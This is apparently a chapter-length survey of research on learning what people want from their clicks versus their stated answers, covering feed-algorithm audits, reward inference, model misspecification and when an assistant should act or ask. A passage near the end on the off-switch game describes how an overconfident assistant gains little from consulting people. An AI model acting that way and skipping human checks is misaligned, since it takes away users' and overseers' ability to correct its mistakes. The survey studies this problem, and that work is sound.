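Some kinds of behavior fit people's stated values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in fall 2024. They correlated each person's ranking of 19 values, such as tradition and caring, with a ranking of how often posts expressed those values, as judged by a language model. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

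The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed. But when the researchers looked at which of these posts the algorithm promoted, the correlation was −0.15, so the algorithm tended to favor values that people ranked lower. They also recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours.

| Action | Correlation with stated values, Democrats | Correlation with stated values, Republicans |
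|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The figures for replies are probably low because people often reply to argue. Code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. With those weights, an angry reply from Nadia could bring her many more posts like the one that angered her.

The evidence about replies is limited, though. The researchers recorded 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. They also have not tested whether replies cause the algorithm to promote the wrong posts.

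The results for follows, likes and reposts suggest that people's stated values are more than polite survey answers, because people also act on them when they choose whom to follow. Reposts are weaker evidence, since other people can see them and someone may repost an article to look well informed.

### Topics people choose and topics they read

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compares users' stated interests with their clicks in a mobile news app. Users chose the news categories that interested them and could change their choices later. The study covers 698 users who clicked on at least one article between January and June 2026.

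For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among the ones they had selected. But when Park swapped selections between users at random, the figure was still 62%. One category received 69% of all clicks, so many users would have matched just by selecting it.

Park also measured the overlap between each person's selections and their three most-clicked categories, or fewer if they had clicked on fewer. The measure, called the Jaccard index, is:

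J = categories in both lists / categories in either list

Suppose Nadia selected health, politics, science, travel and food, but clicked mostly on health, politics and celebrities. Two categories are in both lists and six are in at least one, so her score is 2/6, or 0.33. The average score in the study was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for randomly swapped selections, so people's stated interests were only weakly related to what they read.

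The low average probably makes the disagreement look worse than it was. If Nadia had selected ten categories and her three most-clicked ones were all among them, her score would be only 3/10, even though nothing in her reading contradicted her selections. Also, only 302 of the 698 users had at least five clicks, and their average was higher, at 0.30. But the app kept only each user's latest selections, and some people may have changed theirs to match what they were already reading, which would make the overlap look larger.

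Clicks also depend on where the app puts an article. About 65% of clicks came from headline areas, where editors' choices and breaking news can attract readers who have no lasting interest in the subject. Clicks in the category tabs, which people have to choose to open, fit their stated interests somewhat better.

### Feeds that young adults designed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Each participant first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted to see similar posts in their ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

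The researchers kept only people who showed a gap, meaning that they had engaged with a low-quality kind of post after giving that kind no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who got this far, 34 met the definition, but it is easy to meet, since even an equal split would give each post only 1.25 coins. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common serious conflicts are, and is more useful for showing how people understand them. One participant, for example, had once liked a conspiracy post and then received many similar ones.

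In an interview, each participant picked one of three fictional users, named the values that should guide that user's feed, and built the feed from 15 real posts. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. The participants' feeds resembled a ranking by likes and other engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. A person can want something and still choose posts that don't provide it, so even a carefully built feed is imperfect evidence of what its maker values.

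Kim and colleagues used fictional users so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good, but participants then had to judge what someone else ought to see instead of what they wanted themselves. Nadia might give a fictional student a balanced selection of political news and still want hiking videos herself. This could explain why the participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked feed, while the Twitter users' stated wishes produced a more one-sided feed.

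### How far to trust people's answers

Any weakness in people's answers carries over into audits that treat those answers as ground truth. Some weaknesses depend on the question. If an auditor asks Nadia whether she often reads about celebrities, she has to remember months of reading and decide what "often" means. If the auditor shows her the label "sports," she may think of playing tennis while the platform uses it to mean watching football. Asking about a video she has just seen largely avoids both problems.

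But people can't rate everything they see. Milli and colleagues asked each person about roughly twenty tweets and could not rule out that participants got tired, although they excluded those who failed attention checks. A system also has to guess how broadly each answer applies. If Nadia rejects one celebrity video, she may dislike that celebrity or the whole subject.

A general description covers more, but people leave a lot out. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, had 400 people describe the feed they would like on Bluesky, a social network. An AI interviewer then asked some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of posts they would or would not want. The others received similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built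 from their first description. Those who worked alone were split almost evenly. People's first descriptions evidently left out things that mattered to them, and revising them alone did not help much.

The hardest problem to rule out is that people give answers that make them look good. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence on this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, then used the answers to train models to predict both preferences for new people. In the main experiment, participants received an article chosen for their actual preferences, one chosen for their ideal preferences, or a random one. The table covers the 2,504 participants for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed.

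| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyment (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People chose the "ideal" articles less often and enjoyed them less, but felt better off for having read them. Both sets of recommendations came from models trained on people's answers, so the conflict is between two stated preferences rather than between clicks and stated wishes. People were willing to admit that they wanted to read things they would ideally skip. An auditor can therefore learn about temptation from a questionnaire, but only by asking about it. If the question is vague, such as "Are you interested in this?", each person has to decide which preference to report.

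Some of the apparent benefit of the "ideal" articles could still come from people giving the answer that sounds sensible, such as saying that an article about personal finance was time well spent. The experiment also involved a single article, which everyone had to read whether or not they had chosen it. The evidence would be stronger if people kept using such a service for months.

### What behavior shows better

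Behavior has important advantages over answers. Recording it takes no extra effort from the user, so a system can learn from thousands of actions instead of a dozen ratings. It can also reveal interests that people don't think to mention. In Park's study, 23% of users most often read a category they had not selected, and some of them probably did like it. People also have to spend time to watch a video, but they can claim to like documentaries without watching any.

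People may also undervalue pleasure when they answer questions. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed the "actual" articles more, and enjoyment is part of what people want from a feed. If Nadia says she wants only serious news but happily reads gossip on the train, her reading habits may show what she wants there better than her answer does.

But a system can accurately predict what someone will do without identifying what they want. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so a system trained to predict clicks will learn mostly from those reactions. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the evidence about replies on X. An app might predict almost perfectly which celebrity videos Nadia will finish, even when she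 would rather have seen something else.

Which evidence is better depends on what the system has to decide. Nadia's viewing history is probably the best guide to which of two hiking videos she will enjoy. For deciding whether she wants celebrity videos at all, the app should give more weight to what she has said, since her viewing history would look the same whether they were a pleasure or a habit she was trying to break. The app would have to ask her afterwards to learn whether an evening of videos was worth her time.

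### Combining clicks and answers

Platforms already use some survey answers to interpret behavior. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in the video feed that asks randomly chosen users how well a video matches their interests. Meta's earlier rules for recognizing interest had a precision of only 48.3% when checked against the answers. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of all videos people would say match their interests. Meta adjusts the answers for differences in who responds, then uses them to train a model and combines it with signals such as viewing time.

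Suppose, using invented numbers, that a survey finds that 80% of people who finish a hiking video want more like it, but only 20% of those who finish a celebrity video do. The app could then treat finishing a hiking video as much better evidence of interest than finishing a celebrity video, even for users it never surveyed. But a model trained on survey answers will reproduce any bias in them. If people understate their interest in celebrities, the app will underestimate it for everyone.

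Some evidence suggests that combining clicks with stated wishes helps. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop at which 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers to rank posts can make users more likely to stay with a platform. Staying is also behavior, but in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to come back, so staying should be better evidence of benefit than one long session is. However, the workshop's conclusion rests on the companies' internal experience, which outsiders can't easily check.

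*Compass* (2026) tested a feed that prompts people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. In interviews, participants said they felt more mindful of what they watched. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent than people with ordinary controls did, but neither difference was statistically significant. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how long they watched the kinds of content they had said they wanted to avoid.

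## How a wrong model of behavior leads to a wrong model of wants

A system that learns what Nadia wants from what she opens needs a rule that connects the two. Researchers use the term *reward inference* for estimating a person's reward function, the value they place on each outcome, from their behavior. When the behavior is a series of actions over time, they usually call it inverse reinforcement learning. If the rule leaves out something that affects behavior, such as habit, the system can become very confident about the wrong preferences. Behavior alone isn't enough to determine which rule is right. Researchers disagree about how much harm a slightly wrong rule does.

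### The usual assumption

Most methods assume that people choose better options more often, but not every time:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and R(a) is how much that option is worth to them. exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over every available option a′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they pick the best option almost every time.

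Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality. It is also the standard model for training chatbots on people's choices between two answers, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). The formula has some theoretical support, because researchers have derived it independently from random errors in how people perceive value, from the effort of gathering information, and from a short list of axioms, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out. But its only randomness is noise that pushes people toward each option equally, so it doesn't account for habit, which pushes them toward the same option every time.

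### Gossip and long reports

Suppose a news app repeatedly offers Nadia one gossip story and one long report, and she opens the gossip 80% of the time. With two options, the formula reduces to:

P(gossip) / P(report) = exp(β(R(gossip) − R(report)))

If β = 1, the app calculates that gossip is worth ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39 more to Nadia than reports.

Now suppose that habit adds 2 to gossip's pull without making it worth any more to Nadia, much as the impulsive self does in the two-selves model. The 1.39 then includes the habit, so the true difference in value is 1.39 − 2, or about −0.61, which means she values the reports more than gossip. Without the habit, she would open gossip only 35% of the time.

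Collecting more data makes the app surer of the wrong answer:

| Articles opened | Gossip | Estimated difference | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.39 | −0.8 to 3.6 |
| 100 | 80 | 1.39 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 1.39 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

The range still includes the true value of −0.61 after five articles, but not after 100. This is a general problem in statistics. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) explains that when every version of a model is false, new data tends to move a system's beliefs toward the version that fits the data best. The review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that more data generally doesn't fix this, although it does reduce the influence of a bad initial guess.

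The app would also pass any test of its predictions, because Nadia does open gossip 80% of the time. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a "smart" pantry that restocks itself according to what people eat. Such a pantry would keep buying whatever Nadia ate out of habit.

Some mistakes in the formula are harmless. A wrong β only stretches or shrinks the scale if the same β applies to all of Nadia's choices. If her β is really 2, gossip's apparent advantage is 0.69 instead of 1.39, but the order stays the same. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes changing β for particular choices. Lowering it for suspect choices would give them less influence. This could help if the app also had better evidence, such as what Nadia reads when she has plenty of time. If all of its evidence came from the same habit, no positive β would reverse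 the order.

### Why simplicity doesn't solve the problem

The app can't correct this error by estimating the habit along with the preference, because it has only one measurement, 80%, for two unknowns. A preference of 1.39 with no habit fits the data perfectly. So does a preference of −0.61 with a habit of 2, or one of −5 with a habit of 6.39.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behavior and contains all the person's biases. The system observes only the resulting behavior, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behavior. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because the result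 holds even if the system could correctly predict what they would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce an explanation. By this standard, some of the simplest explanations of Nadia's behavior are absurd:

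- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- She wants exactly what she does at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and gets it wrong every time.

The absurd explanations each need little more than a description of her behavior and a line or two of code. A realistic explanation also has to specify her biases and how strong they are in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. These details make the program longer, so a preference for simplicity favors the absurd explanations.

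Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't reliably distinguish a realistic explanation from one with the opposite wants. If a system reverses every value in the reward function and makes the planner pursue the opposite of what it is given, the two changes cancel out, so the predicted behavior is the same. The program is hardly any longer.

The argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. It also relies on the conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex. This conjecture is plausible because people disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may change their mind when someone explains the opposite view.

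This problem is worse than the ordinary ambiguity in reward inference. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many reward functions can produce the same actions, even with a correct model of behavior. For example, adding 10 to the value of both gossip and reports wouldn't change what Nadia does. This ambiguity is often harmless, and observing people in different situations can reduce it. But different situations don't necessarily reveal whether someone acts from desire or from bias.

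Friends often judge each other's wants and mistakes well, and different observers often agree, so the proof doesn't show that people's wants are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that people can't have learned these *normative assumptions* from observing behavior alone. An AI system would need some of these assumptions too.

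### Adding assumptions or learning the biases

A designer could build in the assumption that regret signals a mistake. If Nadia regularly wished she had read something else, the app would attribute some of her gossip reading to habit. The assumption is reasonable, but someone who thinks people feel too guilty about relaxing could object to it, and no amount of data on what she reads would settle the disagreement.

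Correct assumptions about people's biases can make reward inference much more accurate. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this on simulated people with known biases. Wrongly treating them as Boltzmann-rational reduced accuracy far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one farther away. A system that assumes they saw both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as good.

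Researchers have also built people's attitudes to risk and tendency to overvalue the near future into their models. Others have tried to learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this with five types of simulated bias. Overall, learning a model of the person worked better than assuming they were either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational. For any particular bias, it usually did about as well as the better of those two assumptions, so its main advantage was that nobody had to know in advance which to use. However, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the approach had significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also still applies, so a system that learns biases needs either examples in which it already knows what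 people want, or a starting assumption such as that they are roughly rational.

Some mistakes fade with practice. When Nadia first takes up hiking, she may choose trails that are too steep for her, and her later choices will be better evidence of what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning. They proved that some methods work if the person improves in certain ways, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

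### Looking for other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. Her call fits either of these opposite wants, depending on how she judged her chances.

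If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behavior, as long as they knew what each variable stood for. Nobody can yet read a person's reasons this way. An observer could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but would still have to assume something about how she makes decisions to interpret her play.

A system can also run an experiment. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among several options and learns how often each one succeeds. The system sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds 30% of the time, but the user remembers half of its failures as successes. To the user, the option will seem to succeed 65% of the time (30% plus half of 70%). An unbiased user whose option did succeed 65% of the time would behave identically, so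 the system could never tell the two users apart just by watching.

This bias affects every option equally, so the option that succeeds most often will still seem the best. The system would overestimate how satisfied the user was but could still identify their favorite.

Confirmation bias is more harmful. In the model, a user with this bias tends to dismiss a disappointing result if they expected a good one, and can get stuck with an inferior option forever. Biechy and colleagues proved that the system can detect the bias by making the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will eventually give up on it, while a biased one will probably continue. It would be hard to defend an assistant that gave Nadia bad answers to test her loyalty, but they also describe a gentler version that never overrides the user's choices. The test works only for biases that depend on what the user expects,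 and may not provide any information about a fixed bias.

### How much harm does a slightly wrong model do?

Every model of human behavior will be wrong to some extent, so the size of the resulting error matters. For the gossip example, the table shows what the app would infer if it allowed for a habit but misjudged its strength. The habit's true strength is 2.

| Habit assumed | Inferred advantage of gossip | Order |
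|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | wrong |
| 1 | 0.39 | wrong |
| 1.5 | −0.11 | right |
| 2 | −0.61 | right |

The error in the inferred preference equals the part of the habit that the model leaves out, so each improvement in the model reduces the error, and a fairly good estimate of the habit is enough to rank the preferences correctly.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of behavior can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. For any recorded data on actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, they could construct an imaginary person whose behavior was as close as they liked to the assumed model. Yet the squared error in that person's inferred reward function was more than half of the largest possible. They did this by giving the person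 a bias toward a tiny range around each recorded action. Real biases are unlikely to match the recorded data so closely.

They also found a condition under which the error stays under control:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between real and assumed behavior

The gap is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behavior depends more sharply on the reward. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that as the value of something rises, a choice can't become less likely and then more likely again. If a higher value for hiking makes Nadia less likely to stay home, an even higher value can't make her more likely to stay home. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem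 where it fails.

The researchers tested the idea with simulated players and then with ten people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. People often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, which misled a system that assumed nearly perfect play. As the researchers made the assumed player more like the real ones, the estimate steadily improved, and small errors in the model never caused disastrous results. This is encouraging, but the pad's location was the only unknown, and a system learning what Nadia wants has many more things to get wrong.

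*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic view. It works out exactly which mistakes the usual models tolerate. If a system only needs to identify the best course of action, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes the best action most often in every situation. Nadia's habit violates this condition, because she usually opens the option she values less. If the system needs to rank every possible course of action correctly, the model tolerates only a wrong β.

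That paper counted an inferred reward function as either right or wrong, and suggested that small mistakes would presumably have small effects. Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measured the size of the errors and found that the effects aren't guaranteed to be small. One problem is the discount rate, which is how much less people value a reward if they have to wait for it.

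Suppose Nadia values tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's. Now add 900 points to her reward function for starting a two-day hike and subtract 1,000 points for finishing it the next day. She values the later loss at 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 today, so the two terms cancel and her behavior stays the same. A system watching her therefore can't tell whether they belong in her reward function. But a system that plans with a discount rate of 91% would value the loss at 910, leaving −10, which could outweigh a real preference worth 1. Skalse and Abate proved that even the smallest mistake about the discount rate, or about how the world responds to a person's actions, can allow very large errors of this kind.

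Skalse and Abate also criticize how Hong and colleagues measured error. A preference of 0.01 for gossip is numerically close to one of −0.01, but the two rank the options in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's own measure avoids this problem by comparing how two reward functions rank courses of action. However, it ignores the overall strength of the preferences, so it counts a complete reversal as a huge error even for someone who hardly cares either way.

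Skalse and Abate looked for guarantees that would hold for every possible reward function, including strange ones with large canceling terms. Hong and colleagues mostly tested ordinary biases in small problems where such terms couldn't arise. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions might help, although a designer would have to be sure not to rule out the true one. It is therefore reasonable to expect better models of people to improve reward inference, but there is no general guarantee that a nearly correct model is good enough.

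*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a newer guarantee that depends heavily on its starting assumption. It assumes that people behave exactly as a slightly different reward function would have them behave. The learned reward function will then serve a person about as well as their own behavior does, apart from the usual error due to limited data. This is reassuring for someone who is only slightly mistaken about a task, but for Nadia, doing as well as her own behavior would mean getting more gossip.

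### What the audited errors have in common with the gossip example

The errors found in advertising profiles and assistants' memories can be described in the same terms. Each breaks a different assumption behind reward inference.

| Source of error | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Misread signals | The person chose the action, from the options the system thinks they had |
| Old evidence | The reward function R stays the same |
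| Advertising revenue | The system tries to find the person's true R and doesn't influence their choices |

Misread signals often involve the sum at the bottom of the formula, which should include only the options the person had. Suppose Nadia likes gossip and reports equally, but reports appear on only a quarter of her screens. She opens gossip whenever it is the only option and half the time when both appear, or 87.5% of the time overall. A system that assumes she always had both will infer that gossip is worth ln 7 (about 1.95) more to her than reports. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied mistakes of this kind, which Skalse and Abate say can be catastrophic.

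Near-duplicates cause a similar error. If the app adds a second, almost identical gossip story, Nadia will probably still open the report half the time and each gossip story a quarter of the time. The formula would then value the report ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than either story, although her tastes haven't changed. When a video plays automatically or someone else picks it, Nadia hasn't made a choice, so the formula doesn't apply.

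Even if the formula was right for each choice when it was made, it may give the wrong answer when the system combines old choices with new ones. If Nadia opened reports 80% of the time last year and gossip 80% of the time this year, an equal number of choices from each year will average out at 50%. The system will infer that she is indifferent, although she had a clear preference in each year.

Recording what was on the screen would help with the first kind of error, and letting R change in the model would help with the second. Neither would fix a false label that a platform keeps because the label sells.

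Advertising can also change the behavior that a system learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative ads and then concludes from the sales that they like the products. They suggest that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their choices serve them badly. This definition would cover many manipulative ads, but they acknowledge that it is too broad, because it would also cover a system that merely failed to make someone perfectly rational.

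### From advertising profiles to assistants

The advertising audits are much more useful for understanding why an assistant will be wrong than for estimating how often. Like an advertising system, an assistant that learns from behavior has to assume something about why people do what they do, so the causes of error are likely to be similar. The error rates are a poor guide because Facebook's profiles contained hundreds of labels written for advertisers, while an assistant might store twenty notes about a user's work.

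*Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from records of their activity. It drew some skewed conclusions about one participant because it had observed her only during spring break. It told another participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed, but he didn't see the tension as a problem. His behavior couldn't have shown whether it was one, so the system had evidently added a value judgment of its own. Despite such errors, participants rated actions based on the system's inferences as better at meeting their underlying needs than a comparison system's actions, and about equally useful.

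The analogy between advertisers and assistants is weaker in how they use the inferences. An advertiser can profit from a label that is wrong about most people, but an assistant acts for one person at a time. Its successes with other users don't help Nadia when it sends a message it shouldn't have.

Assistants also receive explicit requests. If Nadia asks for a summary of a long report, her assistant doesn't need to infer what she wants from her reading history. But requests can rest on false beliefs, so the assistant still has to interpret them. In an example from *BASIS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a programmer sees an error message about a missing software package and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the programmer is working in the wrong software environment. Reinstalling it would follow the request without solving the problem.

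An assistant can ask when a request is unclear, which an advertising system rarely does. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to do this for image generation. The researchers removed some details from full descriptions of images and rewarded the assistant for recovering them by questioning simulated users, who could run out of patience. Because the researchers had the full descriptions, they could check which details the assistant had recovered, which a company that has only Nadia's clicks can't do.

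Real users may not have a complete description in mind either. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) observes that people often begin a task without fully formed goals, and trains models to help them work out what they want. The training improved users' satisfaction and made conversations more efficient, including in tests with real people. Helping users in this way also gives the assistant some influence over the wants it is trying to learn. If Nadia hasn't decided what kind of vacation she would like, her answer may depend on whether the assistant suggests the mountains or the coast first.

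## Acting, asking and letting users correct the profile

An assistant with a guess about what Nadia wants can act on it, ask her, or do nothing. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how bad a mistake would be, and how much a question would bother her. In recent tests, most models rarely asked when a request was unclear, and assistants often failed to remember how people liked to be helped. Meta's experiments on Instagram show that editing a profile can quickly change what people see, but probably only a minority of users make such edits.

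### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an assistant thinks Nadia would like to spend Saturday at a mountain hut. Let p be the probability that it is right, b the benefit to her if it is, and c the cost if it is wrong. If doing nothing is worth 0, the average value of acting is:

act = pb − (1 − p)c

A question costs Nadia some time and patience, q. If her answer always reveals what she wants, and the assistant can then provide it for the same benefit, the value of asking is:

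ask = b − q

Comparing these values gives two rules. Acting beats doing nothing when p > c/(b + c), and asking beats acting when:

(1 − p)(b + c) > q

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what Nadia loses if one happens, including both the harm and the missed benefit. The table uses p = 0.77, b = 1 and q = 0.3.

| Action | Cost of a mistake (c) | Value of acting | Value of asking | Best choice | Confidence needed to act without asking |
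|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a trail | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Act | 73% |
| Move a meeting to free up Saturday | 1 | 0.54 | 0.70 | Ask | 85% |
| Pay for a hut with no refunds | 4 | −0.15 | 0.70 | Ask | 94% |

The assistant should ask before paying for the hut, even though it is probably right. If it can't reach Nadia, it should do nothing, because acting would leave her worse off on average. It should also do nothing if asking would bother her more than it would help, for example by waking her at 3 a.m.

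The 0.77 is close to the share of statements about themselves that people accepted in the tests by Monteiro and colleagues and by Shaikh and colleagues. But those people judged whether the statements were true, not whether they wanted a particular action, so p will often be lower than the profile's accuracy.

Nadia's answer may also be wrong, perhaps because she misunderstands the question or hasn't checked her calendar. If her answer leads to the right action with probability r, asking is better than acting when (r − p)(b + c) > q. With r = 0.8, a question about the hut would gain only 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, which is less than q, and the best choice is to do nothing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same principle for systems that can pass a decision to an expert. A system should pass on a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus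 the burden of consulting them, which isn't always when it is most uncertain.

The idea of weighing a question's benefits against its drawbacks predates chatbots. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* traces it to design principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who recommended using dialogue to settle important uncertainties while taking its drawbacks into account.

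### Why the rule needs calibrated confidence

An assistant can only use its own estimate of p. Suppose it is 95% confident that Nadia wants the hut, but its guesses at that level of confidence are right only 77% of the time. It will calculate that paying is worth 0.75 and asking 0.70, so it will pay. On average, Nadia will end up 0.85 worse off than if the assistant had asked.

Underconfidence can do much less harm than overconfidence. If the assistant is only 50% confident about the trail when it should be 77% confident, it will ask a needless question and lose about 0.05. Shaikh and colleagues, whose program was mostly underconfident, think this is the better way to err, and the example supports their view. But an assistant that asks twenty needless questions a day will soon annoy its user.

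Confidence also has to be higher for guesses that are more likely to be right. Suppose half of an assistant's guesses are 99% likely to be right and the other half 55%, for an average of 77%. If a mistake has a value of −4, an assistant that can tell the two groups apart will act on the likelier guesses and ask about the others, for an average value of 0.83. An assistant that knows only the average should always ask, for a value of 0.70.

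### Assistance games

Researchers have studied the choice between acting and asking as an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine both pursue what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced a formal version, in which the machine receives the same reward as the person and so benefits from learning what the person values.

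The person can also help it learn. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the best strategy for both players may involve the person actively teaching and the machine actively learning. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues observed this behavior when they solved larger versions of the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). For example, Nadia might deliberately open three articles about quiet trails to show her news app what she likes. An app that recognized this as teaching could learn more from the three clicks than one that treated them as ordinary reading.

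Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or prevent it. If the person reliably makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the other two options. With only two possible outcomes, b and −c, the gain over the better of the other options is:

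gain from waiting = min(pb, (1 − p)c)

For the hut, the gain is the smaller of 0.77 and 0.92, or 0.77. For the trail, it is only 0.02. The game has no cost for bothering the person, but if a question costs 0.3, only the one about the hut is worth asking. (The gains differ from those in the earlier rule because a "no" here leads to no action, while Nadia's answer there revealed what she wanted instead.)

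The main objection is that p in this formula is the assistant's own belief. If the assistant is 99.9% sure about the hut, the gain shrinks to 0.004, and it will pay without asking even if it is completely wrong. A misspecified model of behavior can produce this kind of confidence, as in the example of the news app that mistook habit for preference and became more certain with every click. The assistant then has little reason to consult people about the errors they most need to correct.

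The argument also requires people to make fairly good decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it. But the same reasoning could lead a system to ignore an adult whose considered choice it misclassified as an error.

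The same paper gives one reason to consult people even when a machine has a perfect model of what they want. They may have information it lacks. For example, Nadia may know that her sister has canceled the trip. Her knowledge helps only if the assistant treats its own information as possibly incomplete.

A designer can also limit how much the assistant relies on its own confidence. If past guesses made with 99.9% confidence were right only 90% of the time, the assistant could treat all such guesses as 90% likely to be right. It would then always ask before paying for a hut, because paying without asking requires 94% confidence. Requiring approval for every purchase would have the same effect without the assistant having to estimate how likely it is to be right. This rule leads to some unnecessary questions, but it still works when the model of the user is wrong.

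Most chatbots have not been trained to ask questions through assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that the usual training, which rewards single responses that people rate highly, discourages questions. It shows that reinforcement learning can solve more complex assistance games than researchers had expected. But the method needs a model of how people respond to the assistant, and a mistake in that model could again mislead the assistant about what people want.

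### Do models ask useful questions?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, analyzed 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that more than half lacked important information. The seven models they tested, from small open ones to leading commercial ones, asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the incomplete requests. Larger models did not clearly ask more often.

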